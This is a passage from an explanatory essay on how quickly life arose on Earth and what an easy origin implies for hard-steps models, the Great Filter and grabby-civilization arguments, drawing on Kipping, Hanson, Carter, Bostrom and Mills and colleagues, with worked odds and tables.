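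Moody and colleagues' date for LUCA may be too early. It is at least half a billion years older than the oldest known fossils, and if genes changed faster in early life than the method allows for, LUCA would appear older than it was. Moody and colleagues also infer that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, so a fairly complex cell would have evolved within some 200 million years of the first oceans. This could mean that evolution was fast or that the date is wrong. Martin and colleagues, relying on fossils and isotopes, say only that metabolism was running by 3.4 billion years ago.

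### What an early date can tell us

Life had to begin early enough for observers to evolve, so its early start is less surprising than it seems. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much evidence remains after allowing for this. They compared the time life took to appear with the longest it could have taken and still left time for us to evolve. In their optimistic case, life took 200 million years and could have taken up to 3 billion, which favors a high rate of abiogenesis over a very low one by 15 to 1. In their conservative cases, life took 800 million years and could have taken up to 900 million, so its early start is almost no evidence for a high rate.

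Spiegel and Turner also showed that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, meaning how probable one considers each rate before looking at the date. They tested several priors on the optimistic case. Treating all rates up to a maximum as equally likely led to the conclusion that life starts easily, while treating all average waiting times as equally likely led to the opposite conclusion. In both cases, the early date hardly changed what the prior already implied.

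Kipping tried to get around this by comparing two extreme possibilities, fast and slow abiogenesis, and asking only how strongly the dates favor one over the other. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the method to the new date for LUCA. Let *T* be the length of the habitable window and *t* the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. If abiogenesis is fast, life is almost certain to appear within *t*. If abiogenesis and the evolution of intelligence are both hard steps, they behave like two points dropped at random in the window, and the chance that the earlier one falls within *t* is about 2t/T. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

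odds for fast abiogenesis ≈ T/(2t)

With a window of 5.3 billion years and a delay of 0.2 billion, the odds are 13 to 1. Kipping calls this a minimum because the odds rise if intelligence evolves faster. The uncertainty in LUCA's date gives a range of roughly 10 to 18, and varying the length of the window never brings the central estimate below 11.

An origin on Mars, as Davies suggested, would make only a modest difference. Kipping estimates that Mars had oceans no earlier than 4.5 billion years ago, about 100 million years before Earth did, which lowers the odds to 9 to 1. He considers an origin around another star implausible because interstellar objects hit Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all of them would have to carry life for one to have delivered it in time.

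Kipping cautions that the estimate of LUCA's age is recent and may not hold up, and that the result applies only to planets with conditions like the early Earth's, which could be extremely rare. The odds of 13 to 1 also assume that both possibilities were equally likely to begin with. Someone who starts out a million to one against an easy origin should still be about 77,000 to one against it.

### Early life and the number of hard steps

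Kipping's model has only one step after abiogenesis, but Carter's later estimate was about six hard steps in all. If abiogenesis is one of *n* hard steps, the chance that the first of *n* random points falls within *t* is 1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ. For small *t* this is about nt/T, so the odds for an easy origin become

odds for easy abiogenesis ≈ T/(nt)

With six hard steps and the LUCA date, the odds are 4.3 to 1 by the approximation and 4.8 to 1 by the exact expression. Three steps are enough to bring the odds below 10 to 1, the usual threshold for "strong" evidence. With many hard steps in the window, an early start is roughly what we should expect even if abiogenesis was very improbable.

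The table shows Kipping's odds for each date and the odds from the exact expression with six hard steps.

| Evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Delay after first oceans (billion years) | Kipping's odds for a fast origin | Odds with six hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.47 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Greenland structures | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
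| Carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

If there were six hard steps, the undisputed fossils provide almost no evidence that life starts easily, and the case depends on the date for LUCA.

That date counts much more heavily against several hard steps before LUCA, such as one in the origin of metabolism and another in the origin of the genetic code. Both would have had to occur in the first 0.2 billion years. If they were two of six hard steps, the chance of that is about 2 percent, so the date would favor no hard steps before LUCA over two by about 50 to 1.

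## What would an easy origin of life change in the arguments about civilizations?

If the origin of life was easy, Earth's history probably contains fewer hard steps than most estimates assume. The number of hard steps affects when civilizations should appear in the universe, and the difficulty of those steps affects how many should appear.

### How many hard steps would be left?

A sequence of *n* hard steps divides the habitable window into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, so dividing the window by the length of one piece and subtracting one gives an estimate of *n*. Hanson and colleagues did this for two intervals in a window of 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, which gives 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5, although uncertainty in that interval allows 5.7 to 26. They settled on a middle estimate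 of at least six.

If abiogenesis was easy, the 0.4 billion years was only a delay and tells us nothing about the spacing of hard steps. The window for hard steps shrinks to 5.0 billion years, and the remaining time gives

5.0/1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.5

If the origin of life was easy, the estimated number of hard steps falls by more than one, because the high estimate was based on life's early appearance. But the 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left are compatible with anything from one hard step to about a dozen, so this single interval doesn't narrow the number much. With one hard step, 22 percent of the planets that complete it would have that much time left or less, and with 12, about 5 percent would have that much or more.

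Hanson and colleagues would move the estimate in the other direction, because they suspect that some hard steps happened before life reached Earth. In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson noted that life from another star system could have had perhaps ten billion years to complete them. Smith and Morowitz's account does not require such a journey, which Kipping considers implausible.

If there are many hard steps, most civilizations that exist by now should have arisen around stars older than the Sun, where life has had more time. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about 10 percent would have a star as young as ours, unless *n* is at most about four or planets stay habitable for at most about 20 billion years. They take this as a sign that either *n* is low or life began on an older planet. An easy origin would help explain a low *n* without requiring life to cross interstellar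 space.

Sandora (2019), however, argues in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* that if the difficulty of the steps varies between planets, most observers should live where unusually few steps are hard. Suppose a typical hard step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in time, and one planet in a hundred has conditions that make one of these steps easy. Those planets would produce about 91 percent of all civilizations. Life might therefore have started easily on Earth because Earth is unusual. Smith and Morowitz can reply that their argument relies on water, hot rock and volcanic activity, which are probably common, but nobody knows how specific the conditions must be.

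### Would humans still look early?

About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times longer. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as tⁿ, where t is the time available, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a thousand times the chance if *n* is three, and a million times if *n* is six. Most civilizations should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future, which makes humans look surprisingly early at 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

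Hanson and colleagues explain this with grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and stop others from arising there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization like ours has to appear before then. Long-lived stars then make little difference, because their planets will be occupied before most of their habitable time has passed.

This explanation is only needed if humans are early. With six hard steps, humans are in the earliest 11 percent of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. With three, they are in the earliest 10 percent if the limit is 15 billion years. With two, they are in the earliest 8 to 12 percent if the limit is 20 billion years, depending on how strongly the calculation is weighted toward large stars. An easy origin means one fewer hard step, which makes it somewhat easier to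 avoid the conclusion that humans are early, but one still has to exclude almost all the planets of small, long-lived stars.

One reason to exclude these planets is that many of them keep one side permanently facing their star. Another is that stellar flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues object that excluding them assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's, and that such problems would matter much less on a world covered by ocean. Smith and Morowitz's argument gives this objection some support, since life that starts at a hydrothermal vent doesn't need sunlight, but it doesn't show that intelligence could evolve in such a place.

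An easy origin of life would not imply more grabby civilizations in this model. Hanson and colleagues assume that our own date is typical of when such civilizations begin, and choose the birth rate that fits rather than calculating it from biology. If the origin of life was easier than they thought, the other steps must be harder to give the same date. The model therefore cannot test whether the origin was easy.

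The number of hard steps does affect the model's other predictions. With a lower *n*, grabby civilizations begin at more widely scattered times, each ends up with more galaxies, and they take longer to meet. In one scenario, with *n* at 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half of the waits before a meeting run from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. With *n* at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, they run from 0.49 to 2.2 billion. (These values of *n* describe whole galaxies, for which the power is usually higher than for single planets.)

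### Where would the improbability go?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. *Where Are They?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), explains why their absence is surprising. Self-copying probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Hanson concluded that there is a "Great Filter", something that makes dead matter very unlikely to give rise to a civilization that spreads through space.

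The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If none of them has produced a civilization of this kind, the chance per star is probably no more than about 10⁻²². This is the chance that life begins multiplied by the chance of all the later steps. If life begins around one star in a million, the chance of the later steps can be as high as 10⁻¹⁶. If life begins around nearly every star, that limit falls by a factor of a million, to 10⁻²².

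Some of those steps may be in our future. Hanson therefore thought that the easier our evolution was, the bleaker our prospects probably are. For the same reason, Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common, and the filter would have to come later. Hanson added that we would learn little from microbes that had traveled between Earth and Mars. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson 2021) extended this reasoning to anything we might find short of a vast civilization.

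A laboratory demonstration that life starts easily would be bad news of the same kind. How bad it would be depends on where else the filter could be. Suppose the filter is a single step, and someone considers it equally likely to be the origin of life, a later step in our past, or a step in our future. Learning that life starts easily should raise their probability that the filter is in our future from a third to a half.

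The effect is smaller if many steps share the improbability. In 1998 Hanson suggested that 11 steps, each reducing the odds by an average factor of 100, could account for the whole filter. The last step was humanity avoiding self-destruction. If the origin of life contributed nothing and the other ten steps shared the improbability equally, each would have to reduce the odds by a factor of about 160. Our chance of passing the last step would then fall from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

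We cannot tell from the fossil record which steps make up the difference, because the timing of a hard step does not depend on its difficulty. The three or four hard steps that might remain in our past could therefore account for all of it. Bostrom considered complex cells a strong candidate, because they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones and, as far as we know, did so only once. But Hanson pointed out that large complex cells, which need oxygen, appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen built up in the air. Much of the delay may therefore have occurred because iron in the oceans was still absorbing the oxygen.

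A future filter would also have to stop almost every civilization. Bostrom argued that asteroids and volcanic eruptions are poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse that delays a civilization by a thousand years wouldn't be enough either. He thought the likeliest candidate was a technology that almost every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. We don't know of any such technology, so an easy origin seems a reason for somewhat more concern about the future, but not for expecting disaster.

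Mills and colleagues note that most researchers who search for alien signals are not puzzled that they have found none, because they have examined so little of the sky. This explains the missing signals reasonably well, but it answers Hanson less well, because his main evidence is that nobody has colonized our solar system or visibly rebuilt the galaxies around us.

### The difficulty of building AI

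Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) applied hard-step reasoning to AI. Several philosophers and technologists had argued that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution had done so. Shulman and Bostrom replied that, because of Carter's selection effect, evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. The timing of evolution limits when that luck could have occurred. For example, there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. An easy origin of life has little bearing on how hard AI is to build, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. The period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, is more relevant. Progress in AI since 2012 is also much more direct evidence of the difficulty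 than anything in the fossil record.

### What if no step was hard?

Mills and colleagues go much further than Smith and Morowitz. They propose that none of the usual candidates was a hard step, including the origins of complex cells, animals and human intelligence. People call these steps hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that.

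An event may look unique because evidence of its other occurrences has disappeared. The ancestor of plants and most algae acquired its photosynthetic structures more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it. Evidence of other origins of life may have been lost in the same way. The paleontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated in 1983 that life could have started at least ten times with only one lineage surviving.

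Successful organisms can also prevent a step from happening again. The first bacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any later rivals before those rivals' chemistry was fully developed. They also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Humans may have done something similar by displacing Neanderthals and other close relatives.

These explanations show that a unique event need not have been improbable, but not that it was probable. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model.

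They also need to explain why humans appeared so late. They argue that environments suitable for each step opened one after another. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need about 88 percent. Complex cells could survive on less than 1 percent, but even that was probably unavailable for the first half of Earth's history.

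If the wait for oxygen was an external delay, the timing evidence for hard steps almost disappears. Any step that required modern air would have a window of 1.5 billion years, made up of the last 0.4 billion and the 1.1 billion still ahead. The formula then gives 1.5/1.1 − 1, or about 0.4 hard steps. Earlier hard steps could still have happened during the wait, but the time remaining would no longer be evidence for them.

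Carter had considered a similar objection in 2007. He doubted that the delay was external, because living things had produced the oxygen. Following Schopf, he suggested that the evolution of sex led to more varied organisms, and that the burial of their remains locked away more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. The rise of oxygen could then have resulted from a hard step. Mills and colleagues cite models in which, once photosynthesis exists, oxygen eventually rises to modern levels without any unlikely event. They concede that if the rise was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive with geological steps in place of biological ones.

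Sandora points out that the oxygen explanation raises the question of why oxygen took almost as long to build up as the Sun's habitable period lasts. Perhaps intelligence reliably evolves after several billion years, but most planets become uninhabitable sooner. Most planets that stay habitable long enough would only barely do so, so observers would usually find themselves near the end of their planet's habitable period. This would explain Carter's coincidence without hard steps if long-lived planets are rare enough.

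Smith and Morowitz's argument does not depend on these arguments about civilizations. It concerns the chemistry that led to life and is compatible with extremely improbable steps later. Mills and colleagues' view leaves much less room for a filter in our past. They allow that Earth's size, composition or orbit might be rare, but if suitable planets are common, the absence of visible civilizations becomes very hard to explain without a filter in our future.

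Observations of planets around other stars could help decide between these views. The table gives the predictions Mills and colleagues make for planets with Earth-like surfaces and atmospheres.

| View | Signs of life | Oxygen-rich air | Signs of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin of life was hard | rare | rare | rare |
| The origin was easy, but photosynthesis that releases oxygen, or the buildup of oxygen, was hard | common | rare | rare |
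| No step was hard | common | common on older planets | common on planets old enough |

A fourth possibility is that photosynthesis was easy and complex cells were hard. Signs of photosynthesis would then be common and signs of technology rare. Carter thought this result would count decisively against his five- and six-step versions, which both treat oxygen-producing bacteria as a hard step, and would favor a two-step version.

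Finding no signs of life would be less informative about Smith and Morowitz's claim. Carter thought even if life started easily and primitive life was widespread, primitive life would probably use up its resources and die out, usually without leaving a signature that telescopes could easily detect. Microbes living on a planet's geological energy might last longer than he supposed, but they would still be hard to detect from another star. Carter thought exploring Mars was a better way to find out whether the origin of life was a hard step.
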